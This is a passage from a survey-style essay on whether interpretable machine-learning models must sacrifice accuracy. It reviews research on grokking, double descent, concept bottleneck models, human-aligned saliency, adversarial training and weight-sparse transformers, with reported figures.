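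*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds that weight decay removes the unneeded frequencies in two-layer networks. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that researchers still cannot fully explain why training arrives at sines and cosines.

The rule is easy to describe because one formula with five frequencies covers all 12,769 pairs. A memorised solution is more like a table of 3,830 separate answers. Nanda and colleagues expected it to be spread thinly over all the frequencies, but did not describe it further. This fits the idea that overfitted models tend to be harder to explain, but does not fully test it, because the researchers decoded only the rule.

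The two solutions can also exist in the same network. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained simpler networks to add modulo 97 and replaced some training answers with random wrong ones. With 30% of the training answers wrong, the networks got only 0.40% of test pairs right, worse than guessing. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with a perfect wave that matched the frequency and position of the strongest wave in them. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% of test pairs right. A check with random weights indicated that the procedure alone did not produce this accuracy.

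These networks contained a readable rule even though almost all their predictions were wrong. Finding the rule required already knowing what kind of pattern to look for.

### Stored cases and stored features

A memorised solution can sometimes be readable. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied a network that compresses 10,000 inputs, called features, into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Only about ten features are non-zero in any one case. Because the compressed version has only two numbers, the researchers could draw how the network stored each case and each feature as an arrow on a flat page.

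With few training cases, the arrows for the cases pointed to the corners of a regular polygon, while the arrows for the features were scattered with no clear pattern. With many thousands of cases, the arrows for five features pointed to the corners of a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other features. At intermediate numbers of cases, neither set of arrows formed a clear pattern, and the test error was higher than with somewhat fewer or somewhat more cases.

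The memorising network was therefore easy to interpret by looking at the training cases instead of the features. But this shows only which cases the network stored, much like the list of points needed to explain the nearest-neighbour model. It gives no general reason for a prediction about a new case.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, although the network needed about 20,000 cases instead of 5,000 to store features. In his tests, the switch came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data, and the strength of weight decay did not affect its timing. The arithmetic networks behaved differently, so the cause of the switch probably depends on the task.

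### More varied game levels

Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, measured both generalisation and readability in networks that play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. They varied the number of training levels across seven values, trained two networks at each value, and tested them on new levels.

Two of the researchers then judged eight features of each network, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They counted a feature as interpretable if it responded consistently to the same objects and affected the network's estimate of success in a sensible way. The table gives averages over both networks, and the last column also averages over both judges.

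| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

Networks that generalised better mostly had more interpretable features. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. But when the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, performance on new levels improved by 11 points while the share of interpretable features did not rise.

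The judgements were also rough, with individual scores for the networks trained on 100 levels ranging from 4% to 53%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis, that varied training data produce interpretable features, "highly unproven". Even if it is right, the variety of the levels improved both interpretability and generalisation, so the experiment does not show that making a network more interpretable would help it generalise.

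The readable features also accounted for only part of how the network worked. All of them came from the third of five layers, because the other layers were much harder to interpret. To check one feature, the researchers edited the weights of a well-trained network to stop it responding to buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with little change in other failures. But when they made buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, it lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit therefore removed only about 40% of the network's ability to avoid buzzsaws, and the rest relied on something the researchers had not identified.

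### Double descent and the counting of parameters

The arithmetic network had the same number of parameters when it memorised as when it generalised, so researchers could not detect the change from its parameter count. Double descent is further evidence that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity. When researchers add parameters to a model, its test error often falls, then rises as the model starts to overfit, which traditional theory predicts. If they keep adding parameters, the error can fall again. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with image-recognition networks trained on photographs, 15% of them deliberately mislabelled.

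*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains that error on new cases peaks when a model can only just fit its training data. A larger model can fit the same data in several ways. For example, suppose the true outcome is always 0, but the only training case has an input of 0.1 and an outcome that noise has changed to 1. A linear model with one weight must set that weight to 10 to fit this case, so it predicts 10 for a new case whose input is 1.

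If we add a second input that equals 1 in both cases, many pairs of weights fit the training case. The smallest such pair is about 0.10 and 0.99, which gives a prediction of about 1.1 for the new case. Both models fit the noise perfectly, but the one with more parameters has a far smaller error on the new case.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reply that the second descent partly reflects how researchers count parameters. They re-examined well-known examples using trees, boosted trees and linear regression. In the tree example, the original researchers added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged them. Adding leaves gives the usual curve, in which error falls and may then rise, while adding trees only lowers the error. Joining the two curves end to end produces the double descent, and Curth and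 colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

They propose counting effective parameters instead. In all these methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the n training outcomes. If the weights for a new case are s₁ to sₙ, the effective number of parameters is

n × average of (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where the average is over the new cases. With 1,000 training cases, copying the nearest one gives 1,000 effective parameters, because one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Averaging the nearest 11 gives 1,000/11, or about 91. Plotted against this number, the test errors in all three examples return to the traditional U shape.

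The effective number of parameters helps to explain generalisation, but it does not measure how readable a model is. Averaging many fully grown trees lowers this number because each prediction draws on more training cases. A forest can therefore be simpler than a single tree in the sense that matters for overfitting, although it is much harder to explain.

Curth and colleagues did not test deep networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports that larger networks in the second descent can be more compressible, which also suggests that they are simpler than their parameter counts imply. However, double descent may have limited practical importance. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear when researchers train increasingly large language models.

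### Several explanations of one network

Researchers still disagree about how networks perform modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that the networks used different methods. One used the "Clock", which adds the two numbers' angles on a circle, as Nanda and colleagues had described. The other used the "Pizza", which averages the numbers' positions on the circle and works out the answer from the direction of the midpoint.

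McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza were versions of one more general method. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, also re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that the supposed Clock added positions, as the Pizza did. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. All these researchers agree that the networks use waves but disagree about the intermediate steps, so a description can evidently pass strict tests without settling what those steps are.

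Networks can also differ in how many neurons they use to carry out the same method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed how training divides its corrections among neurons. The networks learned the same trigonometric method, but the effective number of neurons carrying it out rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

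Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a more extreme version of the problem in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, which output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 different parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. A task with four possible inputs rules out far fewer interpretations than one with 12,769 pairs of numbers. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 such parts.

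Networks trained on modular addition are also unusually easy to explain, because the task has an exact rule, no noise and a short solution that mathematicians already knew. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar waves in an image-generating network, but the task was still modular addition, with pictures in place of numbers. A network that generalises well on photographs may not contain such a short rule.

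Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to decode even their small network, and they doubted that their approach would extend to larger ones without automation. Researchers have since looked for similar circuits in language models, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of such work, found little use of it outside research.

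## Image classifiers: concepts, human-like cues and robust boundaries

Images are the standard example of data on which readable models fail. A decision tree that splits on single pixels can't recognise a bird, because the same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and sky in the next. Object recognition is also nearly noise-free, so a complex network can be much more accurate than a simple model. Researchers have therefore tried to make part of the network readable, and measured whether networks become harder to understand as they become more accurate.

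### Naming the concepts before the label

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. A deep network scores the image for named concepts, and a simpler model then predicts the label from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses this design to identify 200 bird species in a set of 11,788 photographs. The network scores 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black. A linear model then weights these scores separately for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. If the network gets the wing colour wrong, a birdwatcher can correct that score and see whether the predicted species changes.

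Only the step from attributes to species is readable. People can't easily follow how the network computes its score for black wings, but anyone can check that score against the photograph.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training such a model. In the independent version, the label model learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version, it learns from the scores of a concept network that has finished training. In the joint version, both parts learn together, and training minimises

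error on the label + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues also applied the design to knee X-rays. There the label is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, the ten concepts are findings such as bone spurs, and a small network replaces the linear model.

| Model | Species wrong | Attributes wrong | Typical error, knee severity |
|---|---|---|---|
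| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |

Using concepts lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points on the bird images but did not lower it on the knee X-rays. The knee concepts are the findings radiologists use to grade a knee, so they contain nearly everything that determines the label. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network.

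Accuracy should fall when the concepts leave out information about the label. Suppose 20 of the 200 species form ten pairs, and the two species in each pair differ only in a marking that is not among the 112 attributes. If all species are equally common, the best label model can do no better than chance within each pair, so it will misclassify about half of these birds, which adds 5 points of error. This is approximation error, so more photographs would not remove it, but a network that uses the whole image could learn the marking.

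Mistakes in the scores can also reduce accuracy, even if the list of concepts is complete. An error rate of 3.4% on 112 attributes means almost four wrong attributes per photograph, which probably accounts for much of the lost accuracy on the birds. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so the correct attributes would identify any species with a unique combination. When they replaced wrong scores with the true values, accuracy rose substantially. On the knees, correcting two concepts lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

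Koh and colleagues tested whether bird classifiers could cope with a change of background. They pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the jointly trained concept model misclassified 48.2%. Many species share each attribute, so black wings, for example, appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background a less useful cue for recognising them. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to have the same benefit.

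More recently, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, dispute that using concepts must reduce accuracy, calling the trade-off "an artefact of model design". They require that a model use each concept as its user does, that the concepts fully determine the prediction, and that the user be able to follow how the model combines them. To keep accuracy, they consider adding a residual part to the readable model, with constraints meant to keep the whole model readable. Their evidence that accuracy need not suffer comes from language models, where the concepts and data are very different from those in image classification.

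Koh and colleagues had also considered adding a direct connection from the image to the label, which could supply the marking that the list of attributes omits. But a user who corrected the wing colour could no longer be sure that the original error had stopped affecting the label, because the direct connection might also carry information about the wings.

### Concept scores that carry hidden information

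A concept bottleneck model can also recover lost accuracy through leakage, in which the concept scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose crows and ravens have the same recorded attributes, including black wings. The concept network might score crows 0.91 for black wings and ravens 0.97. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the label model can learn to use the difference to tell the species apart. A user would then read that the bird is a raven because it has black wings, when the model actually relied on the slightly higher score.

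Ordinary training does not prevent this. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that such training requires only that the concept be predictable from the score, so the score can also contain other information. The paper's alternative also requires the score to be predictable from the concept. Crows and ravens would then need similar scores for black wings, and the model could no longer use that score to tell them apart.

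The 2020 experiments show signs of leakage. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts very little weight in training on the knee data, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. If the label model had been using the predictions only as measures of the concepts, the true values should have reduced the error.

Leakage may also explain part of the joint model's 4-point lead over the other two bird models, since its attribute scores were only slightly more accurate than theirs. Koh and colleagues converted the joint model's raw scores into probabilities before passing them on. Its species error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but correcting its concepts became more effective. The researchers suspect that the conversion made training harder. Leakage would produce the same result, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 leave less room for hidden differences.

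Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, review the proposed remedies. Some designs add unnamed concepts, or a direct connection from the image, to carry the information that the named concepts miss. The named scores then represent their concepts more accurately but explain less of the prediction. Sinha and Zhang compare ten designs, including the original. Only four address leakage, and none solves all six of the problems they consider.

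The survey also cites experiments in which the model still scored a concept after researchers covered the relevant part of the image. A plausible reason is that, in the bird data, every training photograph of a species is labelled with the same attributes, even if the wings are out of sight. A network can therefore do well by recognising the species and then inferring its wing colour. The concept score would then result from the species prediction rather than explain it.

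### Agreement with the regions people use

Most image classifiers have no named concepts, so researchers need other ways to compare them with people. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) tested 84 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The main data came from an online game in which players revealed the parts of an image that would help a partner recognise it. This produced maps of the important regions for almost 200,000 images.

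For each network, Fel and colleagues calculated the input gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's score. They compared the gradient's ranking of the pixels with the ranking in the human maps. A result of 100% would mean the network's ranking matched the human one as closely as rankings from different groups of people matched one another.

DenseNet121 had the highest agreement, at only 38%. Among the more accurate networks, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate, classified 85.8% of images correctly but had an agreement of 22%. Low accuracy did not guarantee human-like cues either, as BagNet33 had the same agreement with an accuracy of 63%. Half of the networks did no better than a single map, averaged over many images, that mostly marked the centre.

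Input gradients can be noisy, so a poor match might reflect the method more than the network. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a test without them. They showed 199 people images in which only some of the important regions were visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. They measured how quickly accuracy rose, for both people and networks, as more of the image became visible. The more accurate networks again tended to resemble people less.

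However, networks can become both more human-like and more accurate. Fel and colleagues retrained four networks with an added penalty for differences between the network's map and the human one. For a vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy improved by 4%. Two other networks had similar gains, while the fourth became much more human-like but hardly more accurate. The researchers also trained two of the networks with the same settings but without the penalty, and these only matched published accuracies.

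The human maps did give these networks extra information about which parts of the training images mattered. Fel and colleagues suspect that the most accurate ordinary networks rely partly on shortcuts in ImageNet, much as the X-ray network relied on signs of the hospital. Human maps would discourage such shortcuts. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same trade-off again, so the trade-off is still part of the argument that accuracy alone does not make networks more human-like.

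Knowing that a network relies on the same image regions as people explains its predictions only to a limited extent. The network may rely on a bird's head, as people do, but use a texture there that nobody would notice.

### Single units in small and large networks

Another approach is to examine what makes each unit in a network respond. There was some reason to expect larger networks to do better on this measure, because with more units they might not need to store several unrelated features in the same one.

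Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on 767 units from nine networks, which ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

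People were correct about 80% of the time for every network when the examples were real photographs. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were neither easier nor harder to understand. People did worse with artificial images generated to activate each unit, and their scores on these tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

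The 80% figure overstates how understandable the units are, because Zimmermann and colleagues used the images with the most extreme activations in the whole dataset. When they used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, people's performance dropped sharply with real examples and was close to chance with artificial ones. People had mostly learned to recognise a unit's strongest responses, which are rare.

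These results show little conflict between accuracy and the readability of a single unit, but understanding a whole network would mean reading far more units in a large one. GoogLeNet alone has about 7,000 units, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of them would cost around $25,000. The test also assumes that each feature belongs to one unit. If networks spread features across many units, larger networks might be easier to read with another method.

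### Training against worst-case changes

One network in that study was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the image. When shown artificial images, people understood its units much better than those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

Such changes can be too small for a person to see and still make an ordinary network confidently wrong. Adversarial training is the standard defence. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that increases the network's error most, and the network then learns from the altered image. In symbols, training looks for the model that minimises the average of

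max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)

where x is the image, y is its label, and δ is any change within a fixed limit. A common limit lets every colour value in the image move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that making a classifier robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary cases. In a version of the paper's example, the label is +1 or −1, and one input equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 other inputs is 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it is barely better than a coin toss. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

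Suppose an attacker can move each input by 0.06. Shifting all the weak inputs against the label turns 0.03 into −0.03, and their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong input hardly changes, because it is always close to +1 or −1, so a model that uses only that input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any model that is right on 99% of ordinary cases here can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones, however much data it is trained on. In this example, the robust rule is also far easier to read, since it uses one input instead of 10,000.

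### Why the gradients become clearer

A linear model shows why adversarial training tends to produce simpler maps. If pixel i has weight wᵢ and an attacker can move each pixel by ε, the attack can lower the score for the right answer by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Training against the attack therefore works like a penalty on the total size of the weights and pushes many small weights to zero. In a linear model, the input gradient is the list of weights, so a map of the gradient shows a few important pixels and leaves the rest blank. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) extends this argument to two-layer networks. When the attack can make only small changes to the input, training favours a model that balances accuracy and complexity against the average total size of its gradients.

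Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of deep networks given worst-case training traced edges and other features that people notice, whereas the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise. They suggest that this happens because the training makes networks ignore tiny changes to pixels, as people do. According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), the effect also appears without worst-case training, in models that smooth their predictions over random noise in the input.

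Robust networks can also match human judgements better. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used CLIP, a pretrained network that links images with text, to judge how similar images look. The robust versions were more accurate at this task than the originals, even on unaltered images.

Clearer maps are not necessarily reliable, though. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training can make a map change noticeably after a small change to the image, even when the prediction stays the same. Smoothing the network's internal signals made the maps more stable, and people rated them more highly.

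### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues measured how much accuracy robust training loses on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacks in the last column were as large as the changes used to train each robust network, and the ordinary network was tested against all three sizes.

| Largest change in training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, attacked images |
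|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 1% or less |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

With very few training images, adversarial training sometimes raised ordinary accuracy instead, especially on handwritten digits. This fits the earlier theory, in which restricting a model helps most when data are scarce.

Some of the ordinary accuracy lost in adversarial training may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used weaker changes for training images so close to the decision boundary that a change of a tenth of the usual size could push them across it. This improved ordinary accuracy and had almost no effect on robustness. Wang and colleagues think that full-strength changes to such images complicate the boundary for no benefit. If so, adversarial training can make the boundary more complex while making the gradients clearer, because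 a gradient describes the model's behaviour around a single image rather than across all of them, as the boundary does.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published up to 2024 with ordinary ones. Among pairs with exactly the same architecture, models robust to changes of up to 8/255 were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. On ImageNet, the average gap was 8.5 points for models robust to changes of up to 4/255.

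Robust models have become closer in accuracy to ordinary ones. In 2019, the average robust model on ImageNet was 25 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model then available, and by 2024 the gap was about 14 points. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 12 points to 8. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% of attacked ones, much higher on both than the 2018 network in the last row of the table. Larger networks and extra training data probably account for some of this progress.

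One robust ImageNet model was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. But Bunzel used accuracies for ordinary models trained with the original methods, and with improved methods the ordinary model might have been more accurate. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as hard to handle.

Someone who wants clearer gradients but does not need protection from attacks may be able to give up much less accuracy. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* shows maps from a ResNet-50 that stay sparse as the changes used in training get smaller, although training with no changes gives a noisy map. In one test by Tsipras and colleagues, a very tight limit on the overall change to each image lowered ordinary accuracy only from 92.2% to 91.8%. The two results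 come from different networks and datasets, and people do not always understand a sparse map, but together the results suggest that most of the accuracy lost to adversarial training is lost in making the network resist larger attacks.

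## Language models built to be readable

Some text tasks don't need a complex model, although researchers usually group text with images as data that only complex models can handle well. A readable model can count words, and a few words, such as "excellent" or "broke", can be enough to tell whether a shopper liked a product.

### Inferring star ratings from reviews

*Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) compares 26 models that predict a review's star rating from its text. It uses 40,000 Amazon reviews from four product categories, with equal numbers for each rating from one to five stars, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

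The simplest model was VADER, a dictionary that scores words as positive or negative, with a few added rules. The most complex was BERT, a pretrained language network with 183.7 million parameters that had already been trained to rate product reviews. The others were logistic regression, naive Bayes, a support vector machine and a small neural network, each with three ways of turning a review into numbers. The simplest way counts words, TF-IDF gives less weight to words that occur in many reviews, and Word2Vec gives each word a position in a space where words with similar uses lie close together. Atrey and colleagues then repeated all 12 combinations with BERT's predicted rating as an extra input.

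To rank the models by interpretability, they asked 20 experts to rate each one from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on simplicity, transparency and explainability. They combined the average ratings S, T and E with the number of parameters P:

score = 0.2 × (S/S_max + T/T_max + E/E_max) + 0.4 × P/P_max

Each maximum is the highest value among the models, and a higher score means a less interpretable model. Logistic regression scores 0.22, the neural network 0.57 and BERT 1.00. A combined model's score is the sum of its parts' scores, so a model that combines logistic regression, TF-IDF (0.50) and BERT's rating scores 1.72.

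The score is less objective than its formula makes it appear, because Atrey and colleagues assigned the values for the three text representations from common opinion in the field. The parameter term has almost no effect except to separate BERT from the other models, adding only about 0.0001 to the neural network's score. The parameter counts also look wrong. The network's 67,845 parameters are exactly what its layers would need if each review were represented by two numbers, but word counts use one number for every word in the vocabulary.

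VADER was right on 28.4% of reviews and BERT on 54.6%, averaged over the four categories. The table lists this average for each of the other 24 models.

| Model | Word counts | TF-IDF | Word2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 48.0% | 50.5% | 44.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 48.0% | 47.7% | 31.6% |
| Support vector machine | 46.4% | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| Neural network | 50.0% | 50.8% | 42.1% |
| Logistic regression + BERT | 52.0% | 55.4% | 53.8% |
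| Naive Bayes + BERT | 48.3% | 43.9% | 33.1% |
| Support vector machine + BERT | 55.2% | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| Neural network + BERT | 50.4% | 50.4% | 42.7% |

Less interpretable models tended to be more accurate, but the relation was weak and often did not hold. With TF-IDF, the neural network was only 0.3 points more accurate than logistic regression. Without BERT's rating, all four classifiers did worse with Word2Vec than with TF-IDF, although Word2Vec is harder to interpret. Naive Bayes did especially badly with Word2Vec, probably because it treats inputs as unrelated and Word2Vec's are closely related. Adding BERT's rating to naive Bayes with TF-IDF lowered its accuracy by almost 4 points.

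BERT beat the best logistic regression by 4 points, which is the closest these results come to showing that readability reduces accuracy. Part of that lead may come from BERT's earlier training on other product reviews. VADER did poorly partly because its developers designed it for social media posts. No model got much beyond 55%, which suggests that the text often doesn't determine the exact rating. On office products, most wrong predictions were off by only about one star.

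### Forcing most connections to zero

Word counts ignore word order, so they are of little use for continuing a sentence or a computer program. A language model continues text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, from the tokens before it. Simple readable models predict tokens badly, so some researchers have tried to make the neural network itself easier to read.

One obstacle to readability is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the usual explanation, superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping patterns of activity. The same activity in one neuron can then mean different things in different contexts.

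Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, discouraged such overlap by removing most of the connections. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had only about 1 in 1,000 left. With so few connections per neuron, a network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

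The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether an earlier line defined the variable as a set or as text.

For each task, a program searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. The program removed units by freezing them at their average activity, so that they no longer carried information about the current input. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the geometric mean of the number of connections left in the circuits for the 20 tasks.

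### Closing a quotation with nine connections

The circuit that closes quotations has 12 nodes, which are points where the network reads, processes or writes a number, and 9 connections between them. It works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head, which copies information between tokens, uses the first neuron's output to locate the mark. It copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where a positive number produces a double mark and a negative number a single one.

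An attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens in proportion to e^(query × key), where the query comes from the last token and each earlier token has its own key. In an invented example, the query is 5, and the key is 1 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The quotation mark gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94% of the attention. If the mark's type is encoded as +1 for double and −1 for single, the head copies +0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines the answer.

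Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits were sufficient and necessary for their tasks. A circuit still did its task when everything else in the network was frozen, and the network did the task much worse when only the circuit was frozen. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them.

Another circuit let the researchers predict where the model would fail. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose a list counts as nested when this average is above 0.07. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give 0.10, and one gives 0.05, so both lists get the right ending. But two among 50 tokens give only 0.04, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. When the researchers tried long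 lists, the full model did make this mistake, which tests on short lists alone would have missed. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too.

### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average, which made them easier to read. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. A developer with a fixed amount of computing would therefore have to accept a less capable model to gain this readability.

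The two goals also conflict when the total number of weights is fixed, because setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Training then has more positions in which to place the same number of connections, so each position takes more information to specify. One position among a million takes about 20 bits, and one among ten million takes about 23. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average. Similarly, searching for optimal decision trees took more computation but found a smaller model that was about as accurate.

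Nobody knows how far this method can be extended. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think the method is unlikely ever to produce a model as capable as the strongest ones. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The list circuit was already harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217.

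The method may also help explain ordinary networks. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple functions that translated each model's internal activity into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary network, which then assigned the other mark a much higher probability. A similar test with a different signal had a weaker effect. Used this way, the sparse model is a post-hoc explanation, and its fidelity depends on how well the two networks correspond.

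### Explaining single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight is used for. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For one weight, the rule was that it matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

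They then tested the rule on new text. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 2 units above normal, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves the loss 9 units above normal, those places account for 10%. A rule passes if it applies to no more than half of the tokens, the first figure is at least 75%, and the second is at most 25%.

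| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they have the same architecture and training text. The rates exclude weights set to zero, because those weights don't need to be explained.

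Even in the best case, 85% of the remaining weights failed the stricter test. Some of these may still have a clear role, since the rules could describe only patterns in nearby tokens and not, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. The rates changed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the four models kept the same order. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Drori, who trained the two story models, has warned that sparse circuits may be readable without being faithful to the network. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing units at their average activity is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

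### How explainable the strongest models are

The strongest language models are ordinary dense networks, so people have to explain them after training. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

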